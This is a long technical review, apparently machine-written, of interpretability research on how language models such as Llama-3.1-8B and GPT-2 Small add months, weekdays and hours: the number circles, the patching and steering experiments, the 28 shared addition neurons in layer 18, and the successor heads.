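| Models | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Word position | Starting day or month | Last word |
| Layers with the main effect | Early layers, fading around 15 to 17 | Around 18 |
| What they changed | The starting item's point on the circle | The combined result of both inputs |
| Effect on the answer | Follows the new starting item | Follows the new sum |

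Both sets of measurements can be correct, because the model may use the ring only to look up the month's number. If an experimenter moves the point on the ring from August to October in an early layer, the model looks up 10 instead of 8, and its answer changes from February to April. Engels and colleagues observed this effect, and the model can produce it without moving the point around the ring itself.

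Work by Gupta and colleagues, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B, fits this account. At layer 2, they moved the activation for a weekday around the ring in equal steps and measured how much each step changed the later activations and predictions. A step had little effect near any of the seven days but a large effect between two days. Such jumps make sense if the later layers use only the identity of the day to look up its number. A mechanism that rotates the point would benefit more from a smooth response to its angle. Their main test used everyday sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", but the pattern also appeared with questions about adding days.

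After finding the ring of answers in Mistral, Engels and colleagues tentatively suggested that models may produce the answer with a clock or pizza algorithm in their late MLP layers. The patching results for Llama-3.1-8B are strong evidence against a version of this that uses the 7-step or 12-step circle, but not against one that uses the base-10 circles.

The older data fit the newer account for Llama 3 8B, a close relative. Engels and colleagues found that the answer month appeared at the last position around layers 20 to 25. If that model also has the sum by about layer 18, it would convert 14 to February in these later layers. Mistral's ring of answers grows between layers 17 and 29, which could result from either a rotation or a late conversion from a sum. Patching plain sums into its weekday questions would help to tell which.

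### How far the result extends

All the patching between tasks was on one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues note that other models also have circles for numbers and for calendar words, but that this doesn't mean they add in the same way. *Algorithms in a real LLM*, a write-up on a researcher's website, reproduced a related steering experiment with separate code. This makes a programming error less likely, but it doesn't show whether the result holds in other models, because the write-up also used Llama-3.1-8B.

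The questions also only tested counting forwards. "What month is four months before July?" requires either subtracting 4 from 7 or converting four months back into eight months forward. "How many months are there from July to September?" requires finding the difference between two months. An adder alone would not be enough for either question, and the model might use quite different parts for them.

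Desai and Pendharkar included backward steps of one and two places in their experiments, but most of their evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also tested the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, but only ten of its comparisons between tasks met their criteria, fewer than the twelve they had required in advance. Their work therefore can't settle whether Llama uses the same mechanism in both directions.

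Hours are a less demanding test of sharing than months because the question already contains the number the model needs. Writing the hours as words would make the test harder. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) used 144 questions written this way, with offsets and starting hours from one to twelve. A Llama model got 95% of them right when it had to choose among the hour words. Patching "6+8=" into one of these questions should make the model answer "two", since 14 − 12 = 2. In the 24-hour questions that Feucht and colleagues used, the same sum gives 14, which needs no conversion.

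## How do the shared neurons compute a sum?

To find out how Llama-3.1-8B represents the shared sums, Feucht and colleagues trained probes for circles. They then searched the layer-18 MLP for the neurons that produce the sums.

### Circles learned from plain sums

The researchers trained the probes on activations at the last position of prompts such as "6+8=", with both numbers between 1 and 199. For every period from 1 to 150, they trained one probe for the sine of the sum's angle and one for the cosine.

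The probes began to work around layer 15. They fitted clearly at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and also fitted well across a broad range of longer periods. Feucht and colleagues chose 50 and 100 from this range partly because they suit a base-10 system. Since no particular values stood out in the range, the evidence for exactly 50 and 100 is weaker than for the short periods.

The same probes, trained only on plain sums, also produced circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 on hour, weekday and month questions. To test whether the model uses these circles, the researchers steered its answers by moving the point on each circle to the angle for a chosen sum and multiplying its distance from the centre by *α*.

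Feucht and colleagues steered the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, added periods 20 and 50 for months and hours, and used all six circles for plain sums. On average across prompts, the model's answers followed the target in all four tasks. The reproduction in *Algorithms in a real LLM* made the target the model's top answer in 60% of cases for plain sums, 55% for weekdays and 65% for months, all far above chance.

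The month targets ran only from 1 to 12 and the hour targets from 0 to 23. Steering therefore shows only that later layers can turn a number on these circles into a month. The evidence that they also turn 14 into February comes from patching.

For weekdays, steering worked best with Saturday as 0 and Monday as 2, whereas patching had worked with Monday as 5. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this difference, but the two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, the numbers 10 to 16 stand for Saturday to Friday, and the circles used for weekday steering represent these numbers the same way as 0 to 6. An average weekday sum is about 15 on this numbering, so the part of the activation that steering left unchanged could account for the difference of ten.

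### Why steering needs such a large push

Even with *α* set to 10, the model's answers to some prompts were hard to steer. Its answer to "three months after January" hardly changed, while its answer to "seven months after January" matched most targets. In the reproduction, reducing the factor from 10 to 5 raised the success rate from 45% to 65% for weekdays and from 66% to 79% for months. At 20, both rates were close to chance.

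Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete" because the steering made the circles many times larger than normal. The steering therefore doesn't show whether the circles at layer 18 determine the answer at their normal size.

One possible explanation is that the model has other copies of the sum, which a small change can't override. *Algorithms in a real LLM* reports that removing all twelve probe directions at layer 18 lowered accuracy only from 69% to 67% for weekdays, from 66% to 62% for months and from 92% to 86% for plain sums. New probes then found circles of similar quality in what remained, and again after a second removal.

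A different experiment in the same write-up points to less redundancy. Removing twelve newly trained probe directions at layer 18 lowered weekday accuracy from 69% to about 25%, without affecting accuracy on questions about capital cities. Removing such directions at layer 19 or 20 had a similar effect. The write-up doesn't explain why the two results for layer 18 differ, so the number of usable copies is uncertain. Removing the directions at all layers from 15 to 22 still left accuracy at 29% on weekdays and 44% on months, which suggests that the model also has some way to count that these probes miss.

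Patching tests the model with activations of normal strength, because it copies them from real runs. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find subspaces that control arithmetic answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching only the subspace's 11 most Fourier-like directions preserved 84% of the effect of patching the whole subspace, so the circular features seem to carry most of the information about the answer in ordinary arithmetic.

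In Gemma4-12B-it, a Google model, the same kind of patch preserved only 23%. The comparison with Llama is not exact, because Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time and the measurement came from layer 43 of 48, close to the output. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that other models compute sums as Llama does.

### Choosing the 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output vector **d**, the fixed list of numbers that it writes to the residual stream, lies inside the answer subspace that DAS had found for each task:

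*ω* = ‖**R**ᵀ**d**‖ / ‖**d**‖

Here the columns of **R** span the subspace, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The score is 1 for a neuron that writes only inside the subspace and 0 for one that writes only outside it. A random vector would score about 0.06 for a 16-dimensional subspace of Llama's residual stream.

Few of the roughly 14,000 neurons in the layer scored highly. The researchers set the threshold at 0.4 by eye, based on the distribution of scores for plain addition. This gave 28 neurons for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. The 28 addition neurons include all the month and weekday neurons and all but one of the hour neurons.

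The threshold is not very strict, because a neuron with a score of 0.4 has only 16% (0.4²) of its squared length inside the subspace and may also write elsewhere. But the overlap doesn't depend on the threshold alone, since the scores of all neurons in the layer correlated at 0.70 or higher between every pair of tasks.

The counts for months and weekdays are smaller partly because their subspaces had 8 dimensions, compared with 16 for hours and addition, which makes a high score harder to reach. The neurons that didn't qualify for months and weekdays were also the ones with longer periods, which matter less for small sums.

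The neurons write to overlapping directions partly because the answer subspaces overlap. Ablation gives more independent evidence that the tasks need the same neurons.

### What happens without them

The researchers set the 28 neurons to zero and, in a separate test, set every other neuron in the layer-18 MLP to zero. They also reversed the signs of the 28 neurons' activations. The table shows accuracy, with offsets of up to one cycle for the cyclic tasks.

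| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Signs reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

In every task, removing the 28 neurons reduced performance more than removing all the others in the layer. A random set of 28 would almost always come entirely from those others, so removing it would probably have done less damage. The result is also good evidence that the tasks share components, because the researchers chose these neurons for their role in plain addition, and the same neurons also mattered for weekdays, months and hours.

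The 28 neurons do not compute the whole sum by themselves. When the researchers kept only these neurons in layer 18, they left the other 31 layers intact. When they set the 28 neurons to zero, the model still did much better than guessing and answered half the hour questions correctly. Other neurons in layer 18 or in other layers must be able to supply part of the answer.

Reversing the signs did more damage than zeroing, as expected if the neurons write points on circles. Zeroing removes the information, but reversing a point's coordinates moves it half a turn, which replaces the information with wrong information. On the period-10 circle, a sum ending in 4 would then look like one ending in 9, and on the period-2 circle an even sum would look odd.

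Results were less uniform on sets that included offsets longer than one cycle. Keeping only the 28 neurons lowered hour accuracy from 69% to 52% and weekday accuracy from 68% to 58%, but raised month accuracy from 65% to 71%.

### Do the same neurons matter in other wordings?

Feucht and colleagues repeated the ablations on wordings they had not used to find the neurons, again with offsets of up to one cycle.

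| Question | Intact model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, reworded simply | 95.2% | 97.6% | 50.0% |
| Weekday of a deadline | 40.8% | 40.8% | 22.4% |
| Month of a birthday | 50.8% | 51.5% | 34.1% |
| Month in which a baby is due | 18.8% | 27.1% | 13.2% |
| Hour, in military time | 86.3% | 78.8% | 48.4% |
| Hour of a flight | 39.5% | 20.3% | 23.0% |

The pattern matches the original for the two wordings that the model handled well. The deadline and birthday questions also fit, though even the intact model answered at most about half of them correctly. The baby question provides little evidence because the intact model already got it wrong four times out of five.

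The flight question is an exception. Keeping only the 28 neurons halved accuracy, a slightly larger drop than removing them caused. Other neurons in layer 18 seem to matter at least as much for this wording, perhaps because they help extract the time from a longer story.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) also found shared neurons, across a wider range of formats. The researchers searched three Llama-3 models for the neurons most important to bare sums, Python code and word problems, making a separate list for each format. The relative overlap between the lists was greatest when each contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and fell as the researchers added lower-ranked ones.

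They then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Those activations may already have contained the answer, so the result mainly shows that later layers use them the same way regardless of format. The result is compatible with the idea that difficult wording disrupts the inputs to the shared neurons, but doesn't establish it.

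### How multiplication combines two inputs

Llama's MLP is a gated one, in which each neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream **h** and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(**g** · **h**) × (**u** · **h**)

The gate vector **g** and the up vector **u** are fixed weights. SiLU(*x*) = *x*/(1 + e⁻ˣ) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. For example, 3 becomes 2.86 and −3 becomes −0.14.

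Multiplying the gate by the up value lets a neuron respond to a combination of inputs. In neuron 8887, the gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, such as 15:00, and the up value is active when the offset is 1 more than a multiple of five, such as six hours. Their product is therefore large for 15:00 plus six hours, which sum to 21, and for other pairs whose sum is also 1 more than a multiple of five.

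Feucht and colleagues call a neuron split when one of its vectors reads mainly the starting item and the other reads mainly the offset. By their criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons are split on hour questions. They suggest that split neurons let the model combine information from two separate subspaces, but they infer this from activation patterns and did not test it by changing the gate and up values separately.

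A set of idealised neurons shows how such products could add angles exactly. Take four hours after 18:00 on the period-5 circle. The starting hour, 18, has a remainder of 3 and lies at 216° (cosine −0.81, sine −0.59). The offset, 4, lies at 288° (cosine 0.31, sine −0.95). If each gate supplied a coordinate of the hour and each up value a coordinate of the offset, four neurons could produce the four products in the angle-addition formulas:

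cosine: (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81

sine: (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59

These are the coordinates of 144°, the position of 2, which is the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Two of the neurons would write along the cosine direction and two along the sine direction.

Real neurons only approximate this, because SiLU distorts the gate. SiLU(*x*) equals *x*/2 + (*x*/2) tanh(*x*/2). The first term gives the product the formula needs, and the second adds an unwanted term that other neurons would have to cancel. Llama has six neurons for this circle rather than four. When the researchers varied the starting hour and kept the offset fixed, the six contributions summed to a vector that pointed roughly to the correct remainder each time.

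The remaining neurons are mixed, meaning that their gate and up vectors each read both inputs. In one of them, neuron 8409, the up value is negative for "seven hours after 06:00" (sum 13), "seven months after June" (sum 13) and "seventeen hours after 16:00" (sum 33). A mixed neuron can still combine angles. If its gate and up values both follow cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*), their product is close to a square, and small networks trained on modular addition can compute the angle of the sum by squaring.

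On plain sums, all 28 neurons are mixed. So the shared neurons don't receive the two inputs in quite the same way in every task. This fits the DAS results, in which the two numbers in a plain sum were harder to separate before the MLP than a month and its offset were.

### Adding 18 and 4 on several circles

The 28 neurons fall into six groups, one for each period. The researchers identified each neuron's period from how its activation rises and falls as the sum increases, and compared its output vector with the probes for all periods from 2 to 150. The two measurements agreed for every neuron. Output vectors in different groups were at right angles, so each group can write its part of the sum without changing the others.

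For four hours after 18:00, the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 solve these smaller problems at the same time:

| Period | Position of 18 | Position of 4 | Position of the sum | Angle of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 36° |

When Feucht and colleagues plotted the real activations for this prompt, each of the four groups pointed in the correct direction. The sum requires no carrying between digits because each circle wraps around by itself.

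But these four results are the same for 2, 42, 62 and 82 as for 22, and the model has to distinguish 22:00 from 02:00 to answer an hour question. The circles with periods 50 and 100 could do this, but the neurons for those periods were almost inactive on this prompt. The model must get the rough size of the sum from somewhere else. Since it still answered most hour questions correctly after all the other neurons in the layer-18 MLP were removed, much of that information probably comes from other layers.

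Feucht and colleagues also suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods. When they kept only the 28 neurons, accuracy on plain sums fell from 95% to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers. Small sums, like those in clock and calendar problems, would need long-period neurons less, which may be why the two strongest period-100 neurons were relevant only to plain addition.

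### The parity neurons

The period-2 group contains two neurons, which help the model distinguish odd sums from even ones. Neuron 10297 responds when one input is even and the other is odd. Neuron 1712 responds when both inputs are even. Their output vectors point in nearly the same direction within the addition subspace, but neuron 1712's activation is always negative, so the two push the residual stream in opposite directions. By this description, neither neuron responds to two odd inputs, so the model would have to identify those sums as even in some other way.

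Zeroing just these two neurons at the last position moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, whose numbers have the wrong parity. For example, six months after August is February (8 + 6 = 14), so January (13) and March (15) would gain probability. This is the kind of error one would expect without the period-2 circle, which separates neighbouring numbers most widely.

A neuron that does the same work for months and hours fits late-2026 findings that single neurons are more specialised than many researchers had thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, when positive and negative activations are counted separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once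 in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. These general rates make it plausible that addition is the main function of Llama's 28 neurons, but testing that would require examining what the neurons do in ordinary text.

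## How does the model turn a sum into a month or an hour?

After layer 18, Llama-3.1-8B has a sum such as 14, but no month has that number. In the causal model that Feucht and colleagues propose, the network first takes the remainder after dividing by the length of the cycle (14 mod 12 = 2), then looks up the name for that number (2 is February).

The researchers located only the addition in detail. They found a subspace for the starting month just before the layer-18 MLP, but patching it can't show whether it holds the name August or the number 8, since either would change the answer in the same way. The number is more likely, because the addition neurons respond alike to June and 06:00. The researchers did not search for a representation of the cycle's length, and they left how the model converts 14 to February for future work. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes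 this conversion as a "modulo 12 operation" in later layers. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiments show only that the conversion happens, not how.

### Errors on questions that wrap around

Most of the model's errors are on questions whose sum goes past the end of the first cycle. Feucht and colleagues counted Monday as 1 for this comparison.

| Sum | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
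| Within the first cycle | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Beyond the first cycle | 55.0% | 64.9% | 60.6% |
| – in the second cycle | 68.1% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| – in the third cycle | 30.8% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

A model that rotated around a circle should do no worse on these questions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why, using the network trained on addition modulo 113. To add 55 and 71, the network turns 55 steps and then another 71, which takes it past the starting point to 13. It doesn't need a separate step to check whether 126 is too large and subtract 113.

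The comparison exaggerates the effect of wrapping around, because every question with an offset longer than the cycle is in the second row. The published percentages also imply the results for offsets of up to one cycle:

| | Sum within the first cycle | Sum beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 66 of 66 | 52 of 78 (67%) |
| Weekdays | 20 of 21 | 25 of 28 (89%) |
| Hours | 300 of 300 | 259 of 276 (94%) |

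With these shorter offsets, only months show a large gap. The weekday gap is two or three questions. Even for months, a comparison at a fixed offset would be better evidence against rotation.

The patching results suggest that the model's errors come from converting the sum into a month. When the model gave the wrong month, patching still revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. The rate for all month questions was also a little over 60%, so the sum seems to be about as reliable when the model answers wrongly as when it answers correctly. In many of the other 37% of wrong answers, the patch may have failed rather than the addition.

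On large sums, the model tends to favour an answer a constant distance from the correct one, whereas isolated gaps in its memory would produce more scattered errors. It may be getting the tens digit wrong. For example, it might confuse 34 with 24, which has the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and answer "December" instead of "October". Such mistakes would shift months by two, weekdays by three and hours by ten, so measuring the shift in each task would test this explanation.

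### Why the number circles don't give the month

None of the six circles that hold the sum has a period of 12, so the remainder after division by 12 doesn't correspond to a position on any of them. The sums 2, 14 and 26 all mean February, yet they lie at different places on most of the circles:

| Sum | Month | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Period 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
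| 2 | February | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 14 | February | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 26 | February | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 26 |
| 34 | October | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 34 |

The sums 14 and 34 match on the first four circles but belong to different months.

No formula that uses only these circles could give the right month for every whole number. Adding 100 to a sum returns all six circles to the same positions, but it moves the month forward by four, since 100 = 8 × 12 + 4. This problem doesn't arise in the month questions, because their sums never exceed 36 and the period-50 circle is enough to tell those sums apart. The later layers could identify the number and map it directly to a month name, or use it to build a new circle with a period of 12. The ring of answers that appears around layers 22 to 25 fits both possibilities, because month names form a ring in either case.

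### Can the model take remainders when asked?

Feucht and colleagues also asked Llama directly for remainders, using 1,000 prompts of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?", with *a* and *b* from 1 to 200 and *k* from 2 to 100. Accuracy was low for most values of *k*, including 7, 12 and 24. It was lower than on clock and calendar questions even when the researchers limited the sums to the same range, up to three times *k*.

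The model converts 14 to February more reliably than it works out 14 mod 12. This suggests that the conversion is specific to months rather than a general skill. But the explicit prompts are also harder in other ways. The model has to interpret the notation and combine three numbers, while the word "month" already implies a cycle of 12. Copying the layer-18 result of "(6 + 8) mod 12" into a month question would help separate these explanations. If the model then answered "February", that would mean it had computed the sum in the original prompt and failed only to take the remainder.

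### A table or a rule?

The simplest account of the last step is that the model has learned a table in which 2, 14 and 26 each lead to February. The drop in accuracy for larger sums fits this account, because ordinary text often links 8 with August but rarely links 30 with June. A general rule for remainders should work about as well at 30 as at 20. But a rule that subtracts 12 only once could also explain the drop, since it would work for sums up to 24 and fail beyond that.

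A model can also have the right remainders and still fail at arithmetic beyond its training range. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) studied Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, after fine-tuning on arithmetic. The last digits of the two inputs were readable from its activations, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. Additional training on numerical information made the sum's last digit readable, but the model still did not add reliably beyond its training range.

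Several experiments could distinguish a table from a rule:

- **Look for the 2.** Copy the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum from each layer after 18. If the model takes a remainder before it chooses a name, the answer should change from 14 to 2 at some layer. A table would go from 14 to February without a 2. The wrapped hours that appear in later layers can't settle this, because for hours the remainder is also the answer.
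- **Switch off later components.** Losing a component that takes remainders should affect 14 and 26 but leave 2 intact. Losing a component that turns 2 into "February" should affect all three. Separate table entries could fail one at a time.
- **Train on some of the large sums.** Fine-tune the model on questions with sums of 25, 27 and 29, then test it on 26, 28 and 30. Improvement on the untrained sums would favour a rule, although the training might create a rule that the model did not have before.

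It is a further question whether months, weekdays and hours would use the same rule with a different cycle length.

### Which number is Monday?

January is the first month and 00:00 is the first hour, but people disagree about whether the week begins on Sunday or Monday. Patching between weekdays and plain sums works only if Monday counts as 5, while steering works best if Saturday counts as 0. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model's link between days and numbers is noisy because weekdays have no standard numbering.

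They looked for this link in the model's word vectors. The vectors for incoming words showed no clear order. The vectors the model uses to score possible next words did, but with odd shifts. Tuesday was most similar to 16 and Wednesday to 17, while Saturday was similar to 20 and 30.

The last digits of these numbers fit a numbering in which Monday is 5, Tuesday 6, Wednesday 7 and Saturday 10. Because 10 and 0 are at the same point on the circles used for steering, this numbering may explain all three results, as long as only the last digit matters.

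But the last digit is not enough to answer the questions. With Monday as 5, a sum of 6 means Tuesday and a sum of 16 means Friday. The model correctly answered 92% of questions with offsets of up to a week, so it must tell such sums apart, and the explanation doesn't account for this. Feucht and colleagues call the picture "messy" and don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

The uncertainty about the numbering does little to weaken the claim that weekday questions use the shared neurons, because switching off the 28 neurons more than halved weekday accuracy, however the days are numbered. It does weaken the claim that the model works out "three days after Friday" as 9 + 3 = 12, because the researchers chose the numbering after seeing the results of patching in one direction. It also makes it hard to interpret the weekday wrap-around figures, which depend on Monday being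 1.

A stronger test would fix Monday as 5 in advance and run on a pair of tasks that weren't used to choose that number. Copying the result of "two months after April" (4 + 2 = 6) into a weekday question should then give Tuesday, rather than the Saturday expected if Monday were 1.

### Minutes, 12-hour clocks and real dates

No published study appears to have traced how a language model adds minutes, converts a sum to 12-hour time or adds days to a full date. Desai and Pendharkar included clock positions, but only with steps of one or two places, and they did not report results for wrap-around separately.

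Comparing the 12-hour clock with the 24-hour clock would best isolate the step that converts a sum into an hour. Six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock on a 12-hour clock and 14:00 on a 24-hour clock, but the sum is 14 in both cases. If the model adds first, its activations just after layer 18 should contain 14 for both clocks, and only the later steps should differ.

Questions about minutes would also require a carry. Forty minutes after 10:50 gives 50 + 40 = 90 minutes, so the model has to subtract 60 and move the hour from 10 to 11. The model can discard the number of completed cycles in month questions, but here it has to use that number to update the hour. Similarly, it has to update the day for "six hours after 22:00 on Monday", where the answer is 04:00 on Tuesday.

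The weekday ring doesn't seem to provide this carry automatically. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "It was 22:00 on Monday" and found that activations varied with the time of day mainly along a direction almost perpendicular to the ring. Moving the activation halfway from one day to the next changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a direction for "late" or "early" changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore doesn't represent late Monday as a point most of the way to Tuesday, and it would need some other step to change the day at midnight.

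Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, examined how several models represent dates and times with minutes. A circle fitted the dates best when the models were asked who did something first. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, adding noise to as few as two of the directions the researchers had found lowered accuracy, while the same noise in small random subspaces had no detectable effect. The models therefore use these representations, but the tasks involved comparing or classifying times, not adding 40 minutes and carrying the hour.

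Real dates are harder still because the amount to subtract is not fixed. Adding 20 days to the 25th always gives 45, but what happens next depends on the month and sometimes the year:

| Starting date | Subtract | 20 days later |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | 31 | 14 February |
| 25 February, ordinary year | 28 | 17 March |
| 25 February, leap year | 29 | 16 March |
| 25 April | 30 | 15 May |

A single table can't map sums to dates, because a sum of 45 gives a different date for each of the four possible month lengths. The model would have to find the month's length and keep it available until after the addition. Patching could test whether changing only that length, from 31 to 30, moves the answer by one day.

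Conventional software can avoid the problem by counting days from a fixed reference date. *DateSAT* (2026), a system for solving puzzles about dates, uses this method, so adding days is ordinary addition. It uses a 400-year cycle of 146,097 days to convert the count back to a date. But the day count alone isn't enough to add six months, because the number of days in six months depends on the starting date.

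*Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B got only 34.5% of date calculations right, such as finding the date 10,000 days before another. Part of the difficulty may come before any arithmetic, because Llama's tokeniser splits 10271606 (27 October 1606) into 102, 716 and 06, which mixes the month, day and year.

Their internal analysis covered different questions, such as whether two strings name the same date and whether a date is valid. They concluded from the order in which pieces of a date became active that models have no explicit calendar "module". That conclusion is too strong for dates in general, because they had not validated the tracing method and did not use it on addition.

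Japanese era years would test a different kind of conversion, because the count restarts when a new emperor takes the throne, not after a fixed number of years. Five years after Heisei 28 (2016) is Reiwa 3 (2021), and a model can't get that answer by taking a remainder. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) found that models had difficulty with this calendar and left the internal causes for later work. If a model solved such questions by converting Heisei 28 to 2016, adding 5 and converting back, it would be using the add-then-convert method on a calendar that has no cycle.

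## Do other tasks and models share parts for ordered sequences?

Three years before the work on Llama-3.1-8B, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found parts of language models that handle months, weekdays and numbers alike. Their paper, *Successor Heads*, studied how models name the next item in a sequence, a simpler task than adding six months to August. In models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, they found attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". They identified these heads with a successor score, the share of items for which a head given one item favours the next in the sequence.

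### One head for days, months and numbers

GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads, needs only a few of its components to name the next day of the week. In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues gave it the prompt "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" and the same prompt for the other six days. Only head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9, counting from 0) favoured the correct day over the others every time. The researchers then cut the model down to this head, another head that copies the current day, and two MLPs, and forced both heads to attend only to the day's name. The reduced model answered all seven prompts correctly.

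This reduced model, built for weekdays, also named the next month for 11 of the 12 months. Its one miss was "Aug" instead of "August". An even smaller version, without the copying head and the layer 9 MLP, gave the right next number for 83 of the numbers from 1 to 100.

The intact model did badly on the same number prompts, so GPT-2 has a part that can do the task but often doesn't use it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that a general circuit justifies trust in a model's answers to new questions only while the model keeps using that circuit. GPT-2's trouble with numbers shows why this condition matters.

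When an attention head attends to a single word, its output is a fixed matrix multiplied by the activation at that word. The same matrix therefore turns Monday into Tuesday, March into April and 7 into 8, but it could do this with a separate lookup table for each kind of item, each in a different subspace.

### Splitting February into "month" and "2"

To find out whether the sequences share more than a head, Gould, Ong and colleagues tested the idea that a model represents each item as the sum of two parts:

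activation for "February" ≈ index part for 2 + domain part for months

The index part gives the item's place in its sequence, and the domain part gives the kind of sequence. If this is right, combining the index part of "5" with the domain part of "February" should give "May". A successor head would then need only one operation, which raises the index by one and leaves the domain unchanged.

Roman numerals gave a mixed result. Combining an index part with the Roman numeral domain part produced an activation that could be decoded as the right numeral. But after the successor head had acted on such combinations, only 12.5% gave the right answer. Roman numerals therefore seem to share a format with other sequences, but the head's operation on that format mostly fails for them.

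The index part has a decimal structure. Gould and colleagues found "mod-10 features", which respond to the last digit of an item's index. The feature for 2 responds to "2", "32" and "February". A linear probe for the last digit also transferred well between sequences, predicting the correct digit for 94 of 102 tokens. Probes for the remainder after division by 7 or 12 did worse than the last-digit probe.

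This was an early sign that models number the months in ordinary decimal. If each calendar sequence had its own cyclic code, we would expect a period of 12 for months and 7 for weekdays, and we would not expect February to share a feature with 32. Feucht and colleagues later found the same decimal numbering in the sums that Llama-3.1-8B computes for months.

However, a successor head must use more than the last digit. February is month 2 and December is month 12, so both have the feature for 2, but the head has to produce March after February and January after December.

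Gould and colleagues also edited the features directly. For example, replacing the feature for 3 in the token "23" with the feature for 7 should make the head produce "28" instead of "24". Such edits worked for numbers but failed for weekdays and letters. Weekdays were also the difficult case in Llama-3.1-8B. They have no standard numbering, and people seldom number letters either, which may explain this failure too.

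### Recognising a sequence before continuing it

In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) looked for whole circuits in GPT-2 Small. They gave it short texts that name three people, born in February, March and April, and then stop where a fourth person's birth month should come. They also made matching versions with numerals and number words. To find the parts that depend on order, they replaced activations with averages from prompts that listed the items in random order.

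Their score was the correct item's lead over the last item shown, here May over April. The table gives the percentage of that lead the circuit lost without each head. It also includes results from a similar search in Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model.

| Model | Missing head | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| GPT-2 Small | 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
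| GPT-2 Small | 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| GPT-2 Small | 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.25 | 29% | 21% | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | 16.0 | 27% | 14% | 14% |
| Llama-2-7B | 20.17 | 57% | 40% | 27% |

Lan and colleagues chose these heads because they mattered in all three tasks, so the table doesn't show what fraction of each circuit is shared. Head 0.1 is in the first layer and may do general work needed for almost any text. The other GPT-2 heads have more specific roles. Head 4.4 links items of the same kind that are in order. In a prompt with ordered months and shuffled numerals, it linked the months to one another but did not link the numerals to one another. Head 7.11 brings information about the sequence to the last word, and 9.1 is the same head that completes "tomorrow is".

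The two GPT-2 studies give different explanations of what the layer 9 MLP does. The model favours the current item before this MLP and the next item after it. Lan and colleagues conclude that the MLP is mainly responsible for finding the next item and that head 9.1 may only strengthen the answer. The researchers in the weekday study instead thought that the MLP suppresses the current item, which the copying heads had made too likely.

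Removing the MLP lowered Lan and colleagues' score by more than 90%. Because that score measures the next item's lead over the current one, the drop can't show whether the MLP promotes the next item or suppresses the current one. The reduced model that continued 83 of 100 numbers had no layer 9 MLP, so head 9.1 can find the next number without it. This favours the suppression account, at least for single numbers. The MLP might do more when the model has a longer sequence to continue.

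Lan and colleagues also tested whether the parts for sequences matter for arithmetic. In Llama-2-7B, they switched off the attention heads from each sequence circuit and gave the model 50 prompts of each type:

| Prompts | Failures without the sequence heads | Failures without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences in steps of 1 | 96–100% | 3% |
| Sequences in steps of 10 | 96–100% | 4% |
| Two-digit addition | 98–100% | 33% |
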